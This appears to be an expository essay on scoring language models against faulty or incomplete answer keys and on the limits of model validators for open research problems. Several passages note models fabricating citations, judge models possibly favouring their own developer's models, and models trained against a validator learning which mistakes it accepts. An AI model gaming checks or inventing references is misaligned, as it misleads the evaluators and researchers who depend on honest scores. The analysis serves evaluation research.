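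Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Riemann question, and the answer key still lists the answer as "unknown". The model abstains in seven attempts, which earn 1 each, and gives a correct proof in the other, which earns 0. The average is 7/8, so the proof scores 7/8 below average and each abstention 1/8 above it. The update makes the proof less likely and the abstentions more likely, so a model that finds the proof occasionally learns to abstain instead. If all eight attempts had proved the hypothesis, the model would have learned nothing, because they would all have earned 0.

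That much follows from the arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't show how widely the model would apply the lesson. The model might learn to abstain only on that question, or on anything that sounds like a famous conjecture, or it might keep looking for proofs but stop reporting them. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on outdated "unknown" entries and then measures its ability to prove things. One such entry among many thousands of correct ones may well have very little effect.

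Researchers have tested a related question, whether rewards can teach models to abstain at all. Arora and colleagues' models learned to abstain when "I don't know" earned partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two other methods that give a positive reward for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a fixed penalty λ for a wrong answer. TruthRL sets λ to 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of λ. The paper's own method trains a single model to follow whatever confidence target it is given, and largely preserves the model's general abilities.

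These experiments give some reason to expect that a bad answer key would train a model to abstain as effectively as a good one, because the training program receives only the rewards.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The penalties in these methods come from an argument about ordinary tests, which have the opposite fault to an outdated "unknown". If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess can never score less than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way, while the tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for saying "I don't know". They argue that this grading is a large part of why models keep making things up, and that adding a few hallucination tests won't help while the main tests reward guessing.

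They propose picking a confidence threshold t and stating it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is greater than 0 exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the best score answers only when its confidence is above the threshold. At t = 50% a mistake costs 1 point, and at t = 90% it costs 9. (The paper gives the cost at 75% as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.)

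Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold, because otherwise the model has to guess it to choose the best strategy. When the threshold is stated, one model can perform best at every threshold. Some human exams already work this way, including the American Mathematics Competitions and several Indian entrance exams.

Stating the penalty may not be enough by itself to make models abstain when they are unsure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on questions from three existing tests, giving 1 point for a correct answer and taking away up to 100 for a wrong one. At the 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure, yet the models almost never abstained. That much confidence is often justified on one of the tests, GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems, but the other two cover medicine and graduate-level science.

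None of this helps while the answer key is wrong. Kalai and colleagues' rule changes the penalty for an error, and an outdated "unknown" makes the grader count a correct answer as an error. With t = 90%, a model that solves the 17 questions scores −153, the same as one that invents 17 answers, and a model that always abstains scores 0. Each solution should have earned 1 point but lost 9, a difference of 10 points, or 1/(1 − t) in general. This difference grows as the evaluator raises t to penalize fabrication more heavily.

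A model that understood this would also answer less often. If it has probability p of being right, and the key has probability v of accepting a right answer, the model should answer only when p × v is greater than the threshold t. The instruction mentions only the model's confidence in its answer, but the best choice also depends on its confidence in the key. With a 90% threshold, a model that is certain of its proof should still say "I don't know" unless it is more than 90% sure that somebody has updated the key.

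### Holding unchecked answers out of the total

An evaluator who suspects that some "unknown" entries in the answer key are outdated can wait to score definite answers to those questions until someone has checked the entries. In the meantime, those answers count neither for nor against the model, while abstentions still earn credit.

| Model | Outdated key, one mark per match | Outdated key, 90% threshold | Definite answers held out | 90% threshold, after checking |
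|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on all 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| Solves 17 | 83 | −153 | 83 of 83 | +17 |
| Invents 17 answers | 83 | −153 | 83 of 83 | −153 |

While the answers are pending, all three models score 100%. These scores don't distinguish the models, but they are better than ranking the solver below the abstainer because of a wrong answer key. Once somebody has checked the answers, the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose separates the three models very well. A test of this kind therefore needs both the pending pile and their rule, because they solve different problems.

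Holding answers out leaves a loophole, because a model that invents 99 answers and abstains once also scores 100%, from a total of one. The evaluator should therefore report how many answers are pending, and could also give a range. Under simple marking, the solver and the inventor would each have "83 to 100", where the lower figure counts every pending answer as wrong and the upper figure counts every one as right. A wide range means that the checking still has to be done.

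If nobody can do the checking, the evaluator can still drop the solved questions, as already suggested for the Erdős conjectures. In the example, the solver and the abstainer both score full marks on the remaining 83 questions, so a model loses no marks for a discovery but gets no credit for it either.

### Protein functions that nobody has tested for

Biologists faced this problem before language models existed. A protein usually has several functions in a cell, and laboratories have tested for only some of them. If a database doesn't list a function for a protein, the most likely reason is that nobody has tested for it. *Phylogenetic Profiling*, a study of methods for predicting what proteins do, calls this the Open World assumption and warns that counting every prediction missing from the database as false biases the results.

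Suppose a program makes 100 predictions and the database confirms 60, so its reported precision is 60%. If 15 of the other 40 are true but untested, its actual precision is 75%, and 15 discoveries have been counted as mistakes.

The main contest in this field is CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, which has run about every three years since 2010. It is similar to CASP but covers what proteins do rather than their shape. The organisers collect predictions, wait for laboratories to publish new findings, and score predictions only for proteins that gained one. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods shows an improvement* describes the second round, in which a protein could qualify with no experimental record, or with a record in only some of the three branches of the standard vocabulary of functions. *On the state of protein function prediction* reports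 on the fourth round, in which 70 research groups entered 148 methods and the organisers let findings accumulate for five years.

Waiting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After five years, the key still contains only the functions somebody chose to test for, so a correct prediction of an untested function counts against the method. The fourth round introduced a category for proteins that already had known functions and then gained more. Methods did worse in this category, so even good methods are worse at predicting the functions an incomplete key leaves out.

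Researchers disagree about how much this matters for rankings. In 2009 Curtis Huttenhower and colleagues tested predictions in the laboratory for one process in yeast, the building and upkeep of mitochondria. The methods were better than the incomplete answer key had suggested, and the key had lowered some methods' scores more than others, which made comparisons between them misleading. In 2014 Predrag Radivojac and three co-authors simulated how new findings change scores. They agreed that missing entries can change accuracy figures considerably, but concluded that large evaluations were still surprisingly reliable. *Phylogenetic Profiling* also allowed for missing entries, and its main conclusions held up.

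These results are compatible. The missing entries probably lower most methods' scores by similar amounts when the scores are averaged over thousands of proteins. But on a narrow topic, a method can be good at predicting exactly the entries that are missing from the answer key.

CAFA's third round filled in part of the answer key by experiment. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* describes genome-wide screens of mutants in a fungus and a bacterium, which looked for genes involved in movement and in forming biofilms. Together with smaller experiments on fruit flies, these screens produced new findings for more than 1,000 genes. After such a screen, "no" in the key means that somebody looked and found nothing, so it is fair to mark a prediction wrong.

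### Documents that nobody has read

Scoring search engines raises the same problem on a larger scale. Since 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run TREC, a series of contests in which systems search a large collection for documents relevant to a query. Assessors can't read half a million documents for each query, so they pool the top results from the competing systems, typically the first 100 from each, and read only those. They treat every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

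In 1998 Justin Zobel estimated that the pools contained at best 50 to 70% of the relevant documents, but the comparisons between systems still looked reliable. To see how a new system would score, Zobel rescored each system after removing from the key the relevant documents that only it had found. This comes close to measuring the discovery penalty directly, and the penalty was usually a couple of per cent or less.

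Chris Buckley and colleagues reported an exception in 2006. One system at a later contest, TREC 2005, had found many relevant documents that no other system had, and its score fell by more than a fifth when its own contributions were removed from the key. Most systems searched for the words in the query's title, so the pool was biased towards documents containing those words, and an incomplete key would have penalised this system for working differently.

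For most queries in MS MARCO, a widely used collection, the answer key lists a single relevant passage. In 2021, Negar Arabzadeh and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare that passage with the top result from a recent system, and the workers preferred the system's result more often. A system could therefore get a perfect score by returning the passages people liked less. The researchers concluded that scores based on the key might no longer reflect real improvements.

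Search researchers also set unresolved cases aside. In 2004 Buckley and Ellen Voorhees introduced a score that ignores documents nobody has judged instead of counting them as irrelevant. As they removed more of the judgments, this score stayed closer to the original results than the standard scores did.

### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath, a benchmark for language models, provided a large example of a faulty answer key in 2026. It consists of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems with definite answers, often whole numbers, and a program checks models' answers against the key. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. On 11 May, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after people had checked the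 flags, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the share at 42%.

The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the counts, which add up to 147 of the original 350 problems:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems after the audit | 295 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, old version | 50% | 38% |
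| GPT-5.5 Pro, old version | 52.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, corrected version | 87% | 88% |

The GPT-5.4 Pro scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the GPT-5.5 Pro scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). *The Epoch Brief* reports that scores are higher across the board on the corrected version, with similar model rankings. It gives a new score only for Claude Fable 5, so the jump from about 50% to 87% reflects both the corrected answer key and a newer model.

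Only 57% of the old Tier 1–3 problems were sound. If GPT-5.4 Pro scored nothing on the faulty ones, and they were otherwise as hard as the rest, its 50% score would correspond to about 87% (50/0.57) on an error-free key. In Tier 4, where 62% were sound, its 38% would correspond to about 61%. These are probably overestimates, since a model can sometimes match the key on a faulty problem. By this rough calculation, the corrections could account for all of the apparent progress in Tiers 1–3 but less than half of it in Tier 4.

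The old key also distorted forecasts. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated their limit at under 70%. The audit later found that about 58% of the problems were sound. The two figures may be close by coincidence, but errors in the key surely explain some of the apparent limit on the models. By 29 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% on the corrected Tier 4, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which takes its figures from Epoch AI's data. That score would have been very unlikely before the correction, when 19 of the 50 problems had errors.

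Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a smaller correction in January, to two faulty problems. One had an error in its grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade old answers, and it found that four versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Pro had answered correctly. The other had an error in its wording, and when Epoch AI reran the corrected problem, only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. With 48 private problems, each is worth about two points. All the gains went to some of the strongest models of the time, although Epoch AI retested the reworded problem only on models that had already scored over 10%.

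The same entry describes a public problem whose statement contained a mistake. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

### Why similar rankings may not carry over

In the audit, 42% of the key could be faulty without much effect on the rankings. Even a few outdated "unknown" entries may do more harm than ordinary errors, because they give the mark to a model that can't solve the problem. When the key contains a wrong number, that model gets nothing, and neither does a model that can solve the problem.

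Suppose a strong model can solve 90% of a test's questions and a weak one 60%, and both abstain on the rest. Assume also that the questions with bad entries are as hard as the others.

| Key for 100 questions | Strong model | Weak model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 42 wrong answers | 52 | 35 | 17 |
| 42 outdated "unknown" entries | 56 | 52 | 5 |
| 60 outdated "unknown" entries | 42 | 48 | −6 |

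If a share e of the answers in the key are wrong, the strong model's lead is multiplied by 1 − e, so it shrinks but can't reverse, which fits what Epoch AI found. If that share is instead outdated "unknown" entries, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so it shrinks twice as fast and reverses once e passes one half. When every item is keyed "unknown", as in The Impossible Test, there are no ordinary questions to offset the loss, and the model that solves more of the outdated items loses more points on them.

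The table assumes that errors are equally likely on easy and hard questions. That is a reasonable guess for misprints and slips in a proof, but a poor one for open questions, which only the strongest models can solve. A newly outdated entry may therefore lower only one model's score. The Tier 4 correction in January looks more like this case than the full audit does.

Wrong answer keys can also reward memorisation. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, runs a model's code against hidden checks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some checks required details missing from the task description. Models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass because they knew those details. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks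 were also broken. Similarly, a model that had memorised an outdated key would keep answering "nobody knows" and keep getting the marks.

### How large the penalty is in practice

Defenders of items keyed "unknown" can accept this arithmetic and reply that s, the number of questions a model actually solves, is nearly always close to zero. Suppose 22 of KUQ's questions about unsolved problems now have answers, the 5% imagined earlier. A model that answered them all correctly would lose 5 points on that class, 0.6 points on all of KUQ's unknown questions and less than 0.1 points on the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, if each question counted equally. Models' abstention rates differ by tens of points, so defenders can argue that a penalty of a tenth of a point is negligible and not worth a maintainer's time to find.

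For broad tests of everyday questions, that reply is probably right. It gets weaker as the test narrows to questions that researchers care about. If Adamczewski and Bloom had made "unknown" the correct answer for all 68 of their Erdős conjectures, and the models had abstained wherever they had no proof, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 97% because it solved two, while the other four models would have scored 100%. The best model would have ranked last, though by only three points.

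On easier conjectures, such as those in OEIS Open, the penalty is enormous:

| Model | Conjectures settled | Score if keyed "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 78% |

The right-hand column is again based on the assumption that each model abstains when it has no proof, and it ranks the models in exactly the reverse of the correct order. Claude Fable 5 had a larger budget and a smaller sample than the others, but that doesn't affect the order of the other three. Defenders can fairly object that nobody would run an honesty test with $50 or $200 of computing per question. A model that has to answer in a few paragraphs will solve far fewer questions. But the cost of a given result keeps falling, so this objection gets weaker every year.

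An evaluator could settle the dispute for any particular test by collecting every definite answer a model gives to items keyed "unknown", drawing a random sample, and having experts or a proof checker examine the arguments. A bare "yes" shouldn't count as a discovery. For example, a model might give 600 definite answers on a test of 2,000 such items, and the evaluator might sample 300 of them. If the sample includes no discoveries, the true share is below about 1% with 95% confidence, which means at most about 6 discoveries among the 600 answers, or 0.3 points. If the sample includes 40 discoveries, the estimate is 80 in all, or 4 points, enough to reverse the order of two models 3 points apart.

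Nobody seems to have published this measurement for any of the main test sets. It would need repeating for each new model, starting with the strongest, because a check on last year's models would miss most of the penalty.

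## Judging a solution when there is no key and no mechanical check

When no program can check an answer to an open question, somebody has to read it, and experts such as First Proof's referees are scarce. Epoch AI prefers problems with automatic verifiers partly because even people make mistakes when evaluating research papers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Some evaluators therefore use language models as validators, either to reduce the number of answers experts have to read or to replace the experts.

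### Five hundred questions from Stack Exchange

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test made from questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The researchers started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 of its sites and kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all and had enough views and votes. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and a second model, o4-mini, estimated how likely the attempt was to be right and whether the question was clear, objective and solvable in principle. Filtering on these estimates left 7,685 questions. People chose the final 500, mostly by taking the questions with the most votes on the busiest sites.

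Of the 500 questions, 395 are about science, mainly mathematics and theoretical computer science. One history question is about the first overland road from Sweden to Finland. Thirty-five come from a science fiction site, where people often describe a half-remembered story and ask for its title.

Some unanswered questions have answers that people already know. If a question asks for the title of a published story, anyone who remembers the book can answer it, and Nie and colleagues accept that some questions may have gone unanswered for lack of attention. A question can also become outdated when an assumption behind it is disproved. One asks for a problem that must be hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, but the hypothesis has been known to be false since October.

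### Are models better judges than solvers?

The main UQ validator uses OpenAI's o3 to put each answer through three checks:

1. Working only from the answer, o3 infers what the question was, then compares its guess with the real question.
2. It looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The model makes each judgement three times, and an answer moves on only if it passes every time. This can catch real mistakes. One submitted proof relied on the claim that every bounded continuous function can be approximated uniformly by functions that are zero outside a bounded region. The validator rejected it and gave a counterexample, the function that equals 1 everywhere.

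Using a model this way makes sense if recognising a right answer is easier than finding one. To test that, the researchers needed questions with known answers, so they used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists, as a stand-in for unsolved ones. They sampled 500 questions that weren't multiple-choice. o3 answered 20% correctly, but when it judged other models' answers without seeing the key, it was right 65% of the time. Across the models tested, accuracy at judging also rose faster than accuracy at answering.

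These two percentages aren't really comparable, because a judge chooses between only two verdicts. If 80% of the answers are wrong, a program that rejects every answer is right 80% of the time.

The researchers' more detailed results show how much this matters. They tested various validators on 500 answers, of which about 65 were right. The rates for wrong answers in this table follow from the precision and recall they report:

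| Validator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 89% | 13% | 22% |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 45% | 21% | 58% |
| o3, three checks | 34% | 11% | 31% | 82% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three checks, both must accept | 25% | 6% | 40% | 85% |
| A program that rejects everything | 0% | 0% | none accepted | 87% |

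The useless program has the highest accuracy, so accuracy is the wrong measure here. The better validators do help. Screening with the strictest one raised the share of right answers from 13% to 40%, but most of the answers it accepted were still wrong. It also rejected 49 of the 65 right answers, so a model that had made a discovery would probably lose the mark, as it would if the answer key still listed the question as "unknown".

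Making the validator stricter doesn't reliably help. When o3 made each judgement five times instead of three, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 31% to 26%, and o3 also accepted fewer of the correct answers.

### What people confirmed

The validator accepted 75 of o3-pro's answers to the 500 UQ questions (15%), the most of any of the eight models in the paper. By 22 September 2025, people had checked 46 of those 75 answers and confirmed 4. Across all eight models, the validator had accepted answers to 144 questions. People had checked 91 of these and confirmed answers to 10.

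That is a success rate of 11%, but the true rate is probably higher, because wrong answers are easier to confirm than right ones and so get checked first. o3-pro's real score would be 4 out of 500 (0.8%) if all its unchecked answers were wrong, and 33 out of 500 (6.6%) if they were all right. Even the higher figure is less than half the pass rate.

Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. The validator had no access to the web and couldn't look them up.

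In a smaller test, people and the validator both judged 100 answers to UQ questions. They agreed on 98, but 97 of those agreements were rejections. The validator accepted the remaining three answers, and people accepted only one of those.

Human verdicts depend on the standard that people apply. A user of the science fiction site asked about a story in which a man wakes to find that society has collapsed. o3-pro identified it as Wilson Tucker's *The Year of the Quiet Sun*, and the validator accepted the answer. People judged it incorrect because it also included false details about the book's length and publication history. Yet the user who asked later accepted another person's answer, which cited o3-pro's and named the same book. If the answer had been scored against a key containing only the title, it would have been marked correct.

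Checking seems to have stalled since then. In June 2026 UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* listed 10 of the 500 questions as solved by models, the same number as nine months earlier. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, with 88 answers accepted (17.6%), but no confirmed solutions. The leaderboard doesn't show how many of the 88 anyone has checked, so the lack of confirmed solutions is weak evidence that the answers are wrong.

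The person who asked a question is often the best person to check an answer, but may never see it. More than two-thirds of the questions come from MathOverflow, Mathematics, and Science Fiction & Fantasy, three sites that ban AI-generated answers or usually delete them.

### Why most accepted answers can be wrong

Even if a validator makes few mistakes, most of the answers it accepts can be wrong when right answers are rare. Suppose models submit 1,000 solutions to open questions and 2% of them are right. If the validator accepts 90% of the right solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, it accepts 18 right solutions and 98 wrong ones.

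| | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong | 980 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 116 |

Only 18 of the 116 accepted solutions (15.5%) are right. A leaderboard based on the validator would show a pass rate of 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate of 2%.

This validator is much better than any in the UQ tests. It is nine times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, compared with about four and a half times for o3 and Gemini together. It would still save experts a lot of work, since they would read 116 solutions instead of 1,000, and it would reject only two of the right ones.

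### Four judges and no experts

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on validators to judge solutions. It has 82 problems from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics, and the oldest is Goldbach's conjecture from 1742. Seven models had up to 12 hours for each problem, without internet access. Four of them (GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max) then judged all 574 submissions, including their own, without reference solutions.

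The judges had to list what each problem required and check whether the argument established all of it. One problem, for example, was to show that the error in an estimate by the chemist Linus Pauling shrinks to zero for highly connected networks, however large they are. Qwen3.8-Max proved this only for networks below a certain size relative to their number of connections, which counts as partial progress. GPT-6 Astra gave a bound that doesn't depend on size, and all four judges marked the problem as solved.

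Astra had the highest average score, 14.0%. The four judges accepted 15, 13, 9 and 9 of its solutions. All four accepted the same eight, and they disagreed about another seven, so its score would be 9.8% if a solution needed every judge's approval and 18.3% if it needed only one judge's.

All four put Astra first, which makes its lead fairly convincing. The order of the other models depends much more on the judge. GLM-5.3, for instance, solved six problems according to itself and one according to GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding up the judges' verdicts by developer shows a pattern:

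| Judge | Solutions credited to OpenAI's two models | Solutions credited to the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 19 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 | 22 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most generous judge of OpenAI's models and by far the strictest judge of everyone else's. It may be biased towards OpenAI's models. Nie and colleagues found that these models overrated one another's answers when given a simple prompt, although the three checks removed most of this bias. Alternatively, GPT-5.6 Sol may be the best of the four at finding errors, and OpenAI's models may make fewer of them. Experts would have to read the disputed submissions to tell which explanation is right, and none have yet. Li and colleagues say expert review is needed and propose giving specialists a sample that includes unanimous verdicts, split verdicts and rejections, without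 telling them which model wrote each submission.

Even the eight unanimous verdicts need checking, because judges can all miss the same error. Something similar happened to one of the solvers, Kimi K3, when it compared its program for a counting problem with a second, brute-force program. The two programs agreed because both used the same wrong convention, and a separate mathematical identity exposed the mistake.

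The UQ tests indicate how strongly errors can be shared between judgements, at least when one model makes them all. When asked once whether an answer was correct, o3 accepted about 27% of the wrong ones. If repeated judgements were independent, about 0.1% of wrong answers would pass five in a row, but about 6% did.

Different models should share fewer errors than copies of one model, but even a small overlap can let many wrong solutions through. Suppose four judges each have the 90% and 10% acceptance rates from the earlier example, and a solution counts only if all four accept it. If their errors are independent, they accept about 13 right solutions and almost no wrong ones, so 99% of the accepted solutions are right. But if 2% of the wrong solutions contain a mistake that all four judges miss, they accept another 20 wrong ones, and the share that is right falls to 40%.

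### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A model that produces mathematics in bulk leaves people a lot to read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A judge who read only one of the dependent papers could have found every step valid and still been wrong about the result. Validators therefore need to check the results a paper cites as well as its own argument.

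About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, Xena mathematics blog, 2026). OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

Lean code accompanying a paper doesn't always mean that a computer has checked the main result. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mathstodon user, quotes a passage from the Xena post about 290 theorems that came with code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from section 5. OpenAI never said otherwise, but an evaluator who sorted the papers by whether they had code would wrongly treat the main results of these papers as checked.

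Five weeks after the release, Xena's post still mentioned only three retractions, or 0.4% of the manuscripts. That counts only errors somebody has found, but it suggests that the great majority of the papers are sound. If so, they are much easier to judge than the UQ answers, because the model didn't submit a paper for every problem it was given.

Suppose the model had submitted solutions to all 4,000 problems and 372 were right. A validator that accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones would accept about 335 right ones and 363 wrong ones, so 48% of the accepted solutions would be right. If the model had instead submitted 400 solutions, including the same 372 right ones, 99% of the accepted solutions would be right. A model that abstains when it is stuck makes its other answers easier to judge, which is a reason to reward abstention even in a test of discovery.

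### How accurate a validator has to be

Let p be the share of submitted solutions that are right, a the share of right solutions that the validator accepts, and b the share of wrong ones that it accepts. For at least a share P of the accepted solutions to be right, the validator needs

a/b ≥ [P/(1 − P)] × [(1 − p)/p].

What P should be is a matter of judgement, but 95% seems a reasonable minimum for publishing scores that no person has checked. If the validator accepts 90% of right solutions, it can then accept at most this many of the wrong ones:

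| Share of submissions that are right | Wrong solutions it can accept |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1%, or about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.5%, or about 1 in 190 |
| 50% | 4.7%, or about 1 in 21 |
| 90% | 43% |

If only 2% of solutions are right, a validator must be about 930 times as likely to pass a right solution as a wrong one for 95% of the solutions it passes to be right. The best validator in the UQ tests was 4.5 times as likely. Those tests used models from early 2025, and today's models are surely better judges, but nobody seems to have shown that any of them achieves a ratio 200 times higher.

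To be 95% confident that a validator accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrong solutions, an evaluator would have to give it about 3,000 solutions known to be wrong and see it reject them all. The UQ tests had about 435.

The wrong solutions also have to resemble the ones the validator will judge in use. On Humanity's Last Exam, the validator with three checks accepted 11% of wrong answers. GPT-4o's 500 answers to the UQ questions must have been nearly all wrong, so at that rate the validator should have accepted more than 50 of them, but it accepted none. Evidently, either the validator was better at rejecting wrong answers to those questions, or GPT-4o's wrong answers were less convincing. A stronger model might write more convincing ones.

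For a ranking, the validator must also be about equally strict with every model. If it accepts 10% of one model's wrong answers and 13% of another's, the second model gets an undeserved advantage of nearly three points, which is more than most models' entire score on open questions. Nie and colleagues saw this sort of instability when they ranked five models with six validators. Four of the five models came first under at least one validator.

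Allowing repeated attempts makes the requirement stricter still. If a validator accepts 1 in 1,000 wrong solutions and a developer submits 1,000 different wrong solutions to the same problem, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. A developer who trains a model against the validator could have a higher chance, because the model would learn which mistakes the validator accepts.

Validators for a single subject may reach the required accuracy first. Nie and colleagues suggest automatically checking chemistry and physics answers for mismatched units and violations of conservation laws. Such checks can reject some wrong answers with near certainty, though they can't prove that an answer is right.

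Until a validator meets these conditions, evaluators shouldn't publish its pass rate as a score, but they can still use the validator to choose which answers people read first. If they do, they should also have people read a random sample of the answers it rejects. The UQ validator rejected 425 of o3-pro's answers. If experts read a random sample of 50 of those and found one correct answer, they would estimate that eight or nine of the 425 were correct, about twice as many as people have confirmed among the answers it accepted.

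## Telling a discovery from a retrieved answer

An expert or a proof checker can confirm that a solution is right, but the solution alone doesn't show whether the model worked it out or looked it up. In the invented test of 100 questions, a model that looks up the 17 known answers scores 100 under the corrected key, the same as one that works them out.

Whether this matters depends on what the score is for. A patient who asks about a newly settled medical question wants the right answer and doesn't care how the model got it, so the corrected key is fine for a test of current knowledge. It is misleading for a test of research ability, because newer models have more of the solutions in their training data and will tend to score higher even if they are no better at research.

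### Ten "unsolved" problems with published solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom hadn't known about. According to The Decoder, "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake.

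In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe asking GPT-5 to look for a published solution to every problem Bloom listed as open, 685 of them by the end of that month. One of the ten solutions it found was a brief side comment in a 1961 paper, which relied on earlier work in German. Another was in a paper that never mentions Erdős or his problem. Finding such papers is impressive and useful to mathematicians, but it is a different skill from proving something new.

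A model sometimes gives a published proof without citing its source. In the same collection, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan recount asking GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant and correct proof. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had probably absorbed it in training, but the proof is short and uses a classical theorem, so the model could conceivably have rediscovered it, and reading the proof can't settle which happened.

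Similar mistakes continued after October. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price announced on Christmas morning that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős problem 333, which they believed no human had solved. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

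In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. According to Quanta Magazine, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Counting all 13 as discoveries would have more than tripled the true number.

Barreto and Price had better luck that month with problem 728. A forum participant known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, searched for one to this problem and found nothing. But *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists. A literature search can support only the claim that nobody had found one by a given date.

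### Contamination is a matter of degree

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability doesn't come from controlled tests. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing power they used, how much human help was involved, or what he calls "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature".

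Adamczewski and Bloom develop that phrase into a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution that was in its training data. Towards the other, it combines known results in a way that can be legitimate research. Here are some cases, roughly in that order:

| Case | What already existed | What the model added |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1043 | A complete solution | It found the solution and translated the German part |
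| Guruswami and Gopalan's question | The same proof | Possibly nothing |
| Erdős problem 750 (partial result) | A theorem about a slightly different problem | A short step linking the two |
| First Proof's Möbius band problem | A proof of the original conjecture | An adaptation to the variant |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Tools from algebraic number theory | The first successful use of those tools on this problem |

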